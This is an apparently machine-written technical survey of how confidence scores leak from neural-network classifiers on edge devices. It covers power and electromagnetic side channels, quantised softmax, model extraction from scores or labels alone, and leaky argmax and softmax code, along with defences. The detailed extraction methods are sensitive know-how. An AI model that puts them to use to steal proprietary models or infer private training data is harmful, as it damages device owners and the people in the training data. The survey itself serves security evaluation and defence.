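# Leakage of confidence scores from classifiers on edge devices: model theft, exposure of private data, and defences

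## How a classifier on an edge device produces its scores and how a chip gives them away

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a few seconds of sound, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, and many of these now run on edge devices, such as cameras, phones, medical sensors and industrial controllers, which collect the data and run the model themselves, without a server. The hardware includes microcontrollers (single-chip computers with little memory), phones, and FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture). Running the model locally reduces delay and keeps raw data off the network, but it also gives anyone who holds the device physical access to the hardware that runs the model.

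To choose a class, the network computes a confidence score for every class. The scores contain much more information than the name of the winning class, so a manufacturer may prefer a label-only output, which returns the predicted class and no scores. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) notes that some embedded systems expose only a control decision, or no prediction at all. The chip still has to compute the scores, and the computation takes time, draws current and emits a weak electromagnetic field. When a physical or timing effect like these reveals the data a computation handles, it is called a side channel. Researchers have recovered scores from the electromagnetic emission of a microcontroller, and designers can respond with constant-time code, shuffling and masking.

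### From the input to the label

A doorbell camera, for example, may sort each picture into person, animal or vehicle. The camera writes the pixel values into memory, and the first layer of its neural network reads them. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function. ReLU, one of the most common, replaces negative numbers with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer.

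The last layer has one neuron per class. Its outputs, called logits, are the raw scores for the classes before any normalisation. Suppose that for one picture they are 4 for person, 2 for animal and 1 for vehicle. The software typically applies softmax, a function that turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Argmax then finds the class with the highest score, "person", and the application returns that label.

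Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so argmax picks the same class from the logits as from exact probabilities. A developer who needs only the label can therefore leave softmax out. This removes one computation that an attacker might observe, but the logits are still in memory and argmax still has to read them all.

### What softmax keeps and what it discards

For K classes with logits z₁ to zₖ, the probability of class i is

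pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

In the doorbell example, the exponentials of 4, 2 and 1 are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.844 for person, 0.114 for animal and 0.042 for vehicle.

Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(10). The factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. Programmers use this property to prevent overflow. As *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains, practical code first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, which keeps every exponential at or below 1. The doorbell would therefore compute softmax on 0, −2 and −3.

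Someone who obtains the exact probabilities can therefore recover the differences between the logits, but not the logits themselves. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For person and animal, it is ln(0.844 / 0.114), or 2.0. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the label.

The softmax formula on a real chip may differ from the textbook one. Arm, whose processor designs are common in microcontrollers, publishes a library of neural-network functions called CMSIS-NN. Arm notes that the library's older softmax functions use powers of 2 instead of powers of e. With powers of 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 give scores of 0.727, 0.182 and 0.091. The order is the same, but anyone who uses natural logarithms to recover the gaps between logits will underestimate each one by about 31%. Arm has stopped developing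 those functions. The current 8-bit version, described in Arm's *Softmax Functions*, matches Google's TensorFlow Lite Micro bit for bit and works with each logit's difference from the maximum.

### Scores in eight bits

Small devices rarely have the memory or the energy for 32-bit floating-point numbers throughout, so developers quantise the network: they replace its real numbers with small integers. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted. An integer q stands for the real number

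r = S × (q − Z)

where S, the scale, is the size of one step and Z, the zero point, is the integer that represents zero. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the company's current software for on-device models, uses signed integers from −128 to 127 for the outputs of a layer.

Inside the last layer the processor multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and collects the products in a 32-bit sum, to which it adds a 32-bit bias. It then rescales the sum, rounds it and clips it to the 8-bit range. Each logit thus exists twice, first as a 32-bit total and then as a single byte. With a scale of 0.1 and a zero point of 0 for the logits, and with the fixed scale of 1/256 and zero point of −128 that Google prescribes for softmax outputs, the doorbell would hold these values:

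| Class | Logit | Stored logit | Stored logit in bits | Probability | Stored probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 40 | 00101000 | 0.844 | 88 |
| Animal | 2 | 20 | 00010100 | 0.114 | −99 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 10 | 00001010 | 0.042 | −117 |

Quantisation removes some detail from the scores an attacker can recover. With a scale of 0.1, logits of 3.97 and 4.03 both become 40, and everything above 12.7 becomes 127. But quantisation also makes each score easier to recover, because the attacker has only 256 possible values to tell apart. To convert the stored logits into probabilities, the attacker needs the scale but not the zero point, because the zero point shifts all the logits equally.

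Storing probabilities loses more information than storing logits. Rounding to the nearest 1/256 turns any probability below 1/512 into zero. When one class takes nearly all the probability, every class whose logit is more than about 6.2 below the top one is stored as zero, while the stored logits still separate those classes. A leak before softmax therefore reveals more about the unlikely classes than a leak after it.

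### Why the computation is visible from outside

Running time is the simplest side channel. A program with a branch executes different instructions depending on the data, and those instructions can take different amounts of time. For example, an argmax loop keeps the best score so far and overwrites it whenever it meets a higher one. The loop writes once if the logits arrive in the order 4, 2, 1, but three times if they arrive in the order 1, 2, 4. Unless the code compensates, the total time depends on the order of the scores.

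Power use depends on the data even when the instructions are always the same. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, trace this to the transistors: a circuit's power varies with their activity, so a measurement of power contains information about both the operations and the data. In CMOS, the technology of almost all current chips, much of that activity is the switching of bits between 0 and 1. Engineers write the dynamic power as

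P = α × C × V² × f

with C the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the share of the circuit that switches in a cycle. The leak comes from α, which depends on the values the circuit is processing. The same currents create the electromagnetic field, and a small probe close to the chip can pick it up locally.

To predict the effect of a particular value, an attacker or a tester needs a leakage model. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1s in its binary form. The Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits in which they differ. According to *SPARC* (2026), a paper on finding power leakage before a processor goes into production, the weight is the right model when a register starts from zero or another constant, and the distance is right when leakage comes from the transition between two values. For many 8- and 32-bit microcontrollers the weight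 is accurate, in the view of *Exploiting Load/Store Leakage of Sparse Vectors for Key Recovery in HQC* (2026), an attack on an encryption scheme, which uses the model

L = a × HW(v) + b + ε

Here L is the measurement, HW(v) is the Hamming weight of the value v, a and b are constants of the device, and ε is random noise.

The doorbell's stored logits, 40, 20 and 10, all have a Hamming weight of 2, so even a perfect reading of the weight could not separate them. Of the 256 possible bytes, 28 have that weight. The stored probabilities, 88, −99 and −117, have weights of 3, 5 and 4, so the same reading would distinguish them. An attacker may therefore gain a good deal by observing the same scores at several stages of the computation.

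The sign of a logit can be much easier to read than its exact size. Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement, in which negative numbers close to zero consist mostly of 1s, as the table of encodings in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) illustrates. As a byte, 1 is 00000001 and −1 is 11111111. When a 32-bit processor loads the byte for −1, it extends the sign and fills the register with 32 ones.

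The weight model also assumes that every bit affects the measurement equally, which may not be true of real circuits. The OpenVINO paper gives a second, stochastic model with a separate coefficient for each bit. If those coefficients differ enough, two values of equal weight, such as 20 and 40, produce distinguishable measurements.

The chip also leaks information before a logit is complete. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) applies both Hamming models to a neuron's running sum, which starts at zero and adds one product of weight and input at a time. In the last layer, the final sum plus the bias is the logit, so an analysis that starts at softmax misses these steps.

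### From a measurement to a value

A trace is a recording of power use or electromagnetic emission during one run of the model. Most of its readings have nothing to do with the scores, so testers and attackers look for peaks in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to find the ones that do. To calculate the SNR at one instant, they group the readings from that instant across many traces by the value of the score, then average each group. The signal is the variance of those averages, the noise is the variance of individual readings around their group's average, and the SNR is the signal divided by the noise.

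Suppose a device follows the Hamming-weight model with a = 1, and the secret byte is equally likely to take any value. The variance of the byte's Hamming weight is then 2, so a noise variance of 20 gives an SNR of 0.1. If the attacker submits the same input ten times and averages the aligned traces, the variance of independent noise falls to 2 and the SNR rises to 1. A low SNR in a single trace is therefore weak protection if the device allows unlimited repeat queries.

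In simple power analysis, an attacker reads information more or less directly from one power trace or a handful. The method works best on coarse differences. *Differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) described how it can reveal the sequence of instructions, and therefore any branch or comparison whose path depends on secret data. An attacker can also use it to find where one layer of a neural network ends and the next begins.

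Correlation analysis is statistical and needs many traces. To find a weight, the attacker feeds in known inputs and records a trace for each. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker calculates what the product or running sum would have been on each run and takes its Hamming weight. The guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is likely the correct one. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes how attackers divide the secret into small parts, weight by weight or layer by layer, to keep the number of guesses manageable. As *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) stresses, the usual form of the method detects only a linear relation to the Hamming weight, so a correlation near zero in testing does not prove that a device is safe.

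This method suits weights better than logits because a weight stays fixed while the known input changes, so each guess at its value predicts a distinctive pattern across the traces. Logits change with the input, and repeating one input to hold them fixed leaves no variation to correlate.

The natural choice for recovering logits is a profiled attack, in which the attacker first learns how the device leaks by studying a copy they control. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret and Sentieys, 2023) divides the attack into two phases. During profiling, the attacker runs inputs with known logits on the copy and, for each value a logit can take, estimates the average trace and how the readings vary together. These estimates form a template for that value. During exploitation, the attacker records traces from the target device and chooses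 the value whose template makes them most probable. A neural network can replace the templates. A non-profiled attack, such as correlation analysis with a standard Hamming model, needs no copy and relies instead on a general assumption about how chips leak.

### Who is in a position to attack

How much of this applies to a given product depends mainly on the access an attacker can get.

The weakest attacker can only send inputs and see what the interface returns, and cannot measure the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. A label-only device returns one class per query. The response time may reveal some further information, although communication delays tend to blur small differences.

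An attacker who runs software on the same device can do more. A malicious app on a phone may share the processor's caches with the classifier and time its own memory accesses to learn about the classifier's. This attacker may also be able to measure power. Sanjaya and Mishra list earlier attacks that read the power counters built into processors, or that placed voltage sensors inside an FPGA next to the model. Méndez Real and Salvador call this last type of access remote because it yields physical measurements without physical presence. Many microcontrollers run a single fixed program and do not let outsiders add another, so this attacker is more relevant to phones and shared FPGAs.

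The strongest of the three attackers has the device, a probe and an oscilloscope. This attacker may be a thief, an insider or a customer, such as a competitor who bought the product legally. They can choose inputs, repeat them and record as many traces as time allows. Profiling also requires a second device of the same type. In Coqueret and Sentieys's scenario, the attacker buys one on the open market and knows which software framework the target uses. Because most embedded frameworks are open source, the attacker can also modify the code on the second device to produce whatever logits the profiling needs. The attacker does not need to know the architecture of the victim's network, because the softmax code is the same for every network built with that framework.

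An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access. In a black-box setting the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights, and in a white-box setting they know both. There are also intermediate cases, such as a public architecture with secret weights. A claim that a device resists attack means little unless the tester states what access and knowledge they assumed.

### What the attacker is after

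Model extraction means building a copy of a model from what it reveals. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) separates two aims. An attacker who wants accuracy needs a copy that does the task well, perhaps to sell it. One who wants fidelity needs a copy that matches the original's predictions, including its mistakes. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models predict the same class. If the doorbell mistakes a certain large dog for a person, a high-fidelity copy should do so too. Such a copy helps an attacker prepare further attacks, such as searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction.

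Model inversion reconstructs private inputs or typical training data from a model's behaviour. In one variant, the attacker knows some facts about a person and uses the model's output to infer another that is sensitive.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. It is possible because, as Sanjaya and Mishra note, a model is more likely to classify its training examples correctly, and often does so with higher confidence and a wider margin over the second most likely class. If everyone in the training data had a particular disease, learning that a person's record was in it reveals that person's diagnosis.

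## What confidence scores are worth to someone copying the model

Returning only labels protects some models against copying more than others. An attacker without scores may need 50 to 100 times as many queries to copy a simple classifier, which can mean an hour or two of work instead of a minute. Researchers have needed billions of queries to copy even a tiny neural network exactly from its labels. These figures don't apply to an attacker who reads the scores inside the chip.

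### Solving for the weights of a simple classifier

Logistic regression, the simplest case, separates two classes with one weight per input feature and a bias. It computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and turns the result into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is softmax for two classes whose logits are z and 0. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)), a quantity known as the log-odds. Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough.

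Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5. Three queries reveal all of them:

| Input | Score | Log-odds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | bias |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | bias + first weight |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | bias + second weight |

Subtracting the first log-odds from each of the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. Exact scores would give the weights exactly, and even the four-decimal scores in the table give each weight to within 0.001.

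Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this equation-solving attack on logistic regression models for a range of public data sets. The copies took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and they agreed with the originals on every input tested. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance, and the number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training. The researchers also trained a model on Amazon's prediction service to classify handwritten digits into ten classes. Attacking it took 650 queries and 70 seconds.

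### Several classes and 8-bit logits

With softmax and K classes, the ratio of any two probabilities gives a linear equation:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

Each query gives K − 1 independent equations of this kind. If the scores are exact, d + 1 queries are again enough to find all the differences between the classes' weights, and those differences determine every probability and label. Tramèr and colleagues instead used numerical optimisation, adjusting a copy until its probabilities matched the original's. With K(d + 1) queries, or 260 on average, their copies were perfect. For one model with five classes and 530 unknown parameters, 265 queries were enough for a fidelity of 99.96% on test data.

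The same fitting procedure works on networks with a hidden layer between the input and the scores, although it may produce different weights that behave almost identically. For networks with 20 hidden neurons, Tramèr and colleagues achieved a fidelity above 99.9% with 5,410 queries on average.

Most edge devices would not give an attacker such precise numbers. Suppose the logistic regression model above stores its logit in one byte, with a scale of 0.15 and a zero point of 0. The true logits 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5 become 3, 17 and −3, which stand for 0.45, 2.55 and −0.45. The attacker would calculate weights of 2.10 and −0.90. Each logit can be off by up to half a step, so a weight calculated by subtracting one logit from another can be off by up to a whole step.

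A larger input reduces this error. At (5, 0) the logit is 10.5, which the device stores as 70. Subtracting the stored bias and dividing by 5 gives a first weight of 2.01. If the device accepts only a narrow range of inputs, the attacker can send many different inputs and fit the weights to all the answers, so the rounding errors largely cancel out. Repeating the same input does not help, because the device rounds the logit the same way every time. Storing logits in 8 bits therefore slows equation solving but does not prevent it.

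The 32-bit sum that the processor holds before rescaling is more useful to an attacker than the rescaled logit. In a one-layer integer classifier, raising one stored input by 1 changes this sum by exactly the stored weight for that input. An attacker who could read the sum exactly would need only d + 1 readings per class, where d is the number of inputs, to recover every integer weight without rounding error.

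Equation solving does not work on decision trees. A tree reaches a class through a series of yes-or-no tests and gives every input that ends at the same leaf the same score, so the score can help an attacker recognise the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues changed one feature at a time and watched for the score to change, which showed where the tests lay. They recovered a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves in 1,722 queries and a tax-data tree with 318 leaves in about 101,000.

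### Taking a ReLU network apart with scores

Fitting a model to the scores produces a close copy, but to recover the network's actual weights, attackers use the kink in ReLU at zero. Within a small region of inputs, every neuron stays either active (its sum is positive) or inactive, so the whole network is a linear function. At the edge of the region, one neuron switches and the slope of the scores changes abruptly.

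The attacker measures slopes by finite differences. To find the slope of a score f along input i, they raise that input by a small amount ε and calculate

(f(x + εeᵢ) − f(x)) / ε

where eᵢ is a step of length 1 along input i. The full set of slopes is the gradient.

Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), and the next layer multiplies the result by 3 and adds it to the contributions of other neurons. An input where 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 equals zero is called a critical point. To find one, the attacker moves along a line through the input space until the output's slope changes between two points, then locates the change by binary search. When the neuron becomes active, the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by −3 along x₂, whatever the other neurons contribute.

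The attacker cannot tell how much of the 6 comes from the neuron and how much from the next layer, but the ratio of the two changes equals the ratio of the neuron's weights. The weights up to a common factor, here (1, −0.5), are the neuron's signature. The critical point then gives the bias on the same scale. The size of the missing factor does not matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight applied to its output leaves the model's output the same.

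The sign matters because the neuron ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) switches at the same inputs as ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) and causes the same change of slope, but is active on the opposite side. A copy with the wrong sign would turn the neuron on when it should be off. Once the attacker has the signatures and signs of the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input, treat those as the inputs of the second layer, and repeat the process for each later layer.

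*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) traces how this method developed. Jagielski and colleagues used critical points to extract networks with one hidden layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the idea to deeper networks in 2020, but they found the signs by trying every combination. This is feasible for a layer of 10 neurons, which has 1,024 combinations, but infeasible for a layer of 64, which has about 18 billion billion. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with a test of each neuron. They nudged the input to push the neuron first one way and then the other. The scores change more on the active side, because ReLU blocks the neuron's contribution on the inactive side.

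These attacks need very precise scores. The query-only attacks in Coqueret and colleagues' comparison, whether they used scores or labels, were all tested on 64-bit data. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant digits, so an attacker can use a step of one millionth and still measure a slope to about ten decimal places. With 8-bit logits and a scale of 0.1, a step that small usually leaves the logit unchanged. When the logit does change, it jumps by 0.1, and the apparent slope is 100,000. To bring the error below 0.01, the attacker would need a step of 10, which would probably cross many neurons' switching points at once.

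A fully quantised network also rounds the output of each layer, so its output changes in steps and is only approximately linear between critical points. For a typical 8-bit model on a microcontroller, a copy fitted to the model's outputs is therefore a more realistic threat than exact extraction through the interface.

### Copying from labels alone

A device that returns only labels reveals much less per query than one that returns scores. The name of one class out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while ten 8-bit logits can carry up to 80. But the attacker can learn more from each label by choosing inputs close to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

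In the logistic regression example, (0, 0) and (0, 1) have different labels, so the boundary lies between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten rounds locate the boundary at (0, 0.5) to within about a thousandth. A second search finds another boundary point at (−0.25, 0). The log-odds are zero at both points, so the second weight must be −2 times the bias and the first weight 4 times the bias. The label at (0, 0) shows that the bias is positive.

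After a little over 20 queries instead of 3, the attacker knows the weights and bias only up to a common factor. They could be 2, −1 and 0.5, or 4, −2 and 1. Both models give the same label for every input, so further labels can't show which is the original. The copy has perfect fidelity, but its confidence scores may be quite different from the original's.

For more complicated models, Tramèr and colleagues trained copies on labels collected from the original. In the adaptive version of this attack, they trained a first copy, queried the original on the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain, and trained again. The table shows the average number of queries and the resulting fidelity on test data.

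| Model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% |

Lowd and Meek's earlier boundary search for two-class models was more accurate than adaptive retraining when many queries were allowed, but it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving.

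For an online service that charges for each prediction, a hundredfold increase in queries may remove the reason to steal the model. The increase matters less when the attacker has the device. At ten predictions per second, 26,000 queries take 43 minutes and 108,200 take three hours. But these models were small, and copying a modern image classifier would take far more queries.

On some devices, the attacker cannot set the model's inputs directly. A doorbell camera resizes and normalises each picture first, and a voice-controlled device may convert sound into a spectrogram. Lowd and Meek's search fails if the attacker cannot freely choose the inputs that the model receives. Retraining is less sensitive to this restriction. Tramèr and colleagues saw no major loss of accuracy for linear models when the service encoded the features itself.

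### Recovering a ReLU network exactly from labels

Labels have no slope to measure, but the decision boundary has a shape. In a ReLU network it consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches. Chen and colleagues used labels to extract very small networks in 2024, with a method whose cost grew exponentially. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues published a method that they said ran in polynomial time, meaning that its cost grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, describe it step by step:

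1. The attacker takes two random inputs with different labels and finds a point on the decision boundary between them by binary search.
2. A second search close by gives another boundary point, and the two points set a direction along the boundary.
3. The attacker follows this direction until it leaves the boundary. The boundary has bent there, so a neuron has switched. Ito and colleagues call this place an intersection point, because it lies both on the decision boundary and on the surface where the neuron switches.
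4. On each side of the bend, the attacker works out the normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary, by making small searches along every input.
5. The attacker repeats all this many times and groups the intersection points that belong to the same neuron.

The grouping is necessary because labels reveal a normal's direction but not its length. With scores, the attacker gets the signature directly by subtracting one gradient from the other. With only labels, the attacker knows that a first-layer neuron's weights point somewhere in the plane containing the two normals. A second intersection point for the same neuron gives a second plane, and the signature lies along the line where the two planes meet. For deeper layers, the attacker first works out the effect of the layers already recovered, then does the same calculation.

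Carlini and colleagues found each neuron's sign by moving along the boundary in both directions from an intersection point and measuring the distance until a neuron in a later layer switched. That distance is usually shorter on the active side. A single comparison is unreliable, so they took a vote over about 100 points for a neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 for one deeper in the network.

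How far this attack had been demonstrated matters to anyone who relies on label-only output. Coqueret and colleagues credit it with extracting a network with four hidden layers and, by its dimensions, about 935,000 parameters. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the experiments on trained networks used a white-box implementation of the sign recovery. It calculated the normals from the true weights and detected switching neurons by inspecting the network's internals. Carlini and colleagues later added a complete black-box attack on an untrained, artificial network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its hidden weights were orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and its biases kept each hidden neuron active about half the time, which makes signs much easier to find.

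The 2026 paper by Ito and colleagues replaces the walk with a calculation on data the attacker already has. The neuron contributes to the boundary's normal only on the active side of a bend, so the angle between the normal and the signature varies more from point to point on that side. In a test on a trained network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method correctly identified 506 of 510 signs using 50 intersection points per neuron. The older method identified 337 from the same points. The test gave both methods error-free signatures and normals.

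The researchers then ran what they believe is the first complete black-box, label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. The targets classified 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each. The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of random inputs. Recovering the output layer required no extra queries, because the attacker could calculate its inputs from the recovered layers and already had plenty of points where two classes tied.

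The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise test inputs. The paper gives no agreement rate for real images, but the recovered hidden weights were very close to the true ones.

Copying took about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and 106 billion for each six-layer one. A device that makes 100 predictions per second would need about 20 months to answer the first number of queries and 33 years to answer the second. Collecting intersection points took nearly all the queries, at roughly 265,000 per point. This work is easy to divide, so an attacker with ten devices could finish in about a tenth of the time.

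The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as inputs, and that the network is fully connected and runs in high-precision arithmetic. An 8-bit camera model violates at least the assumptions about inputs and precision. If a pixel has only 256 levels, a binary search along that pixel ends after eight steps and can only place the boundary somewhere between two neighbouring levels.

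Other researchers are working to remove some of these limits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the first. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists label-only attacks on convolutional networks (the usual type for images) that shrink an image by averaging neighbouring values, known as average pooling. The known attacks still need scores if the network uses max pooling, which keeps the largest value instead. The same paper reports that Canales-Martínez adapted SOE, another sign-recovery method, to labels in 2025. *Normal Alignment* (2026) combines an extended version of SOE with an improved vote and claims to recover every sign exactly in polynomial time.

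### Neurons that rarely switch

Faster sign recovery does not help with a neuron that the attacker never sees switch between active and inactive. Ito and colleagues (2025) argue that this undermines the claim of polynomial time. To find an intersection point for a neuron, the attacker generally needs one input that activates it and another that does not. If the neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). For a neuron that is inactive on one input in a million, that is about one pair in 500,000.

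In networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer, trained on the same two image collections, the probability that each layer's rarest neurons would switch fell exponentially with depth. In a search for a million intersection points, the number belonging to each neuron was closely proportional to its probability of switching.

A copy can leave out neurons that are almost never active. But those that are almost always active, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, contribute to nearly every prediction. If the attacker omits even one of these, the signatures in the next layer are wrong and the errors carry forward.

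The same paper proposes a way around the problem. ReLU doesn't change the output of a neuron that is always active, so the neuron's weights combine with those of the next layer. The attacker can estimate the combined effect from neurons in that next layer, which switch more often. The copy behaves like the original as long as the persistent neuron stays active, which it nearly always does. The researchers could identify no persistent neurons in the small networks used in the 2026 experiments, so those experiments did not test this use of the technique.

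Rare neuron switching is an unreliable defence because it depends on how training happened to turn out and hinders only attackers who want the exact weights. Someone who trains a copy on labels does not need to know which neurons switch.

### Rounding the scores or withholding them

Some applications need a confidence score, for example to ignore uncertain detections, and the mildest restriction is to round it. With scores rounded to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker in the first example gets weights of 1.95 and −0.98 instead of 2 and −1. In tests on softmax regression, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on equation solving. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than retraining on labels. Rounding to three or four decimals seriously hindered attacks on most of the decision trees they tested, because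 more leaves ended up with the same score.

An attacker can also undo rounding with more queries. A score displayed to two decimals changes from 0.62 to 0.63 when the true probability is 0.625. By searching for an input where the display changes, the attacker finds a point whose probability they know almost exactly. A label-only output for two classes works the same way but has a single threshold, at 0.5, so it leaves the scale of the weights unknown. Two different thresholds are enough to determine that scale.

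Top-1 output returns only the winning class and its score. With two classes, this hides nothing, because the other probability is one minus the score. With more classes, it hides how the remaining probability is divided. For example, a score of 0.844 for "person" does not tell the attacker how "animal" and "vehicle" share the other 0.156. Each query then gives one equation instead of K − 1, so the five-class model with 105 features would take at least 424 queries to copy instead of 106, which is little deterrent. The score still varies smoothly with the input, so the attacker can measure slopes.

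Label-only output is clearly the strongest of the three, and there is little reason to return scores if a product doesn't need them. It delays the copying of a linear model by minutes or hours. It makes a ReLU network very hard to copy exactly through the interface, but anyone who can collect enough labels can still make an approximate copy.

### Scores read inside the chip

All three restrictions apply only after the chip has computed the 32-bit sums and the stored logits. An attacker who recovers those values from the chip's emissions gets them at their original precision.

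Such an attacker can return to the less demanding methods, such as solving equations for a linear model or fitting a copy to the scores for a neural network. The measurements are still noisy, although averaging reduces the noise, and a trace may reveal only part of a value, such as its Hamming weight. The attacker may not need complete scores, however. Coqueret and colleagues combine labels with electromagnetic measurements that show whether individual neurons are active.

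The query counts for label-only attacks apply to a device only if its confidence scores stay inside the chip. If the scores leak, evaluators should treat the device as though it returned them, while allowing for errors in the attacker's readings.

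## Finding the places in the inference code where scores leak

An evaluator checking whether a device leaks its scores can trace the inference code backwards from the label. At each step, the evaluator looks for branches or memory addresses that depend on a score, and for operations whose duration depends on their inputs. Constant-time code has none of these, although its power use still varies with the data.

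### The argmax loop

In many programs, the argmax loop described earlier looks something like this, here written for ten 8-bit scores:

```
best = -128;
label = 0;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    if (score[i] > best) {
        best = score[i];
        label = i;
    }
}
```

Suppose the scores for classes 0 to 9 are 12, 31, 7, 54, 20, 49, 3, 11, 60 and 5:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
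|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12 | 31 | 7 | 54 | 20 | 49 | 3 | 11 | 60 | 5 |
| Best so far | 12 | 31 | 31 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 60 | 60 |
| Update | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The loop updates the maximum at positions 0, 1, 3 and 8. The last update gives the predicted class, 8. The earlier updates show that class 8 scored higher than class 3, class 3 higher than class 1, and class 1 higher than class 0. Because the other positions caused no update, class 2 scored no higher than class 1, and classes 4 to 7 scored no higher than class 3, so the runner-up must be class 3 or class 9. Ten different scores can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Knowing only the label narrows these to 362,880, and knowing the update pattern narrows them to 15,120.

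The pattern of updates does not show how far apart the scores are. But an attacker who can choose inputs can change an input gradually until the update at position 1 disappears. At that point classes 0 and 1 have equal scores, even if the label stays 8. An attacker who sees only labels can find ties only between the two highest-scoring classes.

The attacker can see the pattern only in a trace that shows when each update happens. The total running time shows at most that there were four updates.

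Wu, Wu and colleagues demonstrated the leak on a real chip in *Cracking the AI Nut*, a poster at the cryptographic hardware conference CHES 2025. They recorded the power use of an STM32F407VG microcontroller while it classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The code for the network came from X-CUBE-AI, a tool that converts trained models for this family of chips. They read the predicted digit from single power traces by finding the last update of the maximum. The poster includes plots but no success rates, so it is evidence that the branch was visible on this board, but not of how reliably an attacker could read it.

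Wu and colleagues want only the prediction, so they treat the earlier updates as irrelevant. Those updates are more valuable than the prediction to someone copying the model, because a person holding the device can often see the prediction anyway.

As a defence, the poster proposes using a Fisher–Yates shuffle, a standard algorithm for random permutation, to randomise the order in which argmax visits the classes. The position of an update then no longer identifies a class, unless the attacker can also read the random order.

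Developers may write their own argmax loop outside the neural-network library, so inspecting the library alone can miss it. The application may also test the scores in other ways. For example, if the doorbell camera sends an alert only when its confidence in "person" exceeds 0.8, whether it sends one reveals which side of 0.8 the score was on.

### Softmax code that skips classes

If the device calculates probabilities, softmax is the next place to look. It may find the highest logit with another loop that keeps a running maximum, which would leak the same pattern as argmax. Removing the branch from argmax achieves little if softmax has already leaked the ranking.

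Some softmax code also skips classes whose scores are too far below the maximum to affect the result. A comment in the Arm Compute Library source code on ML Platform describes a setting called DIFF_MIN, a threshold for the difference between a score and the maximum that determines whether softmax takes the score into account. Arm's 8-bit softmax for microcontrollers and Nuclei's version for RISC-V processors each have a parameter with the same name.

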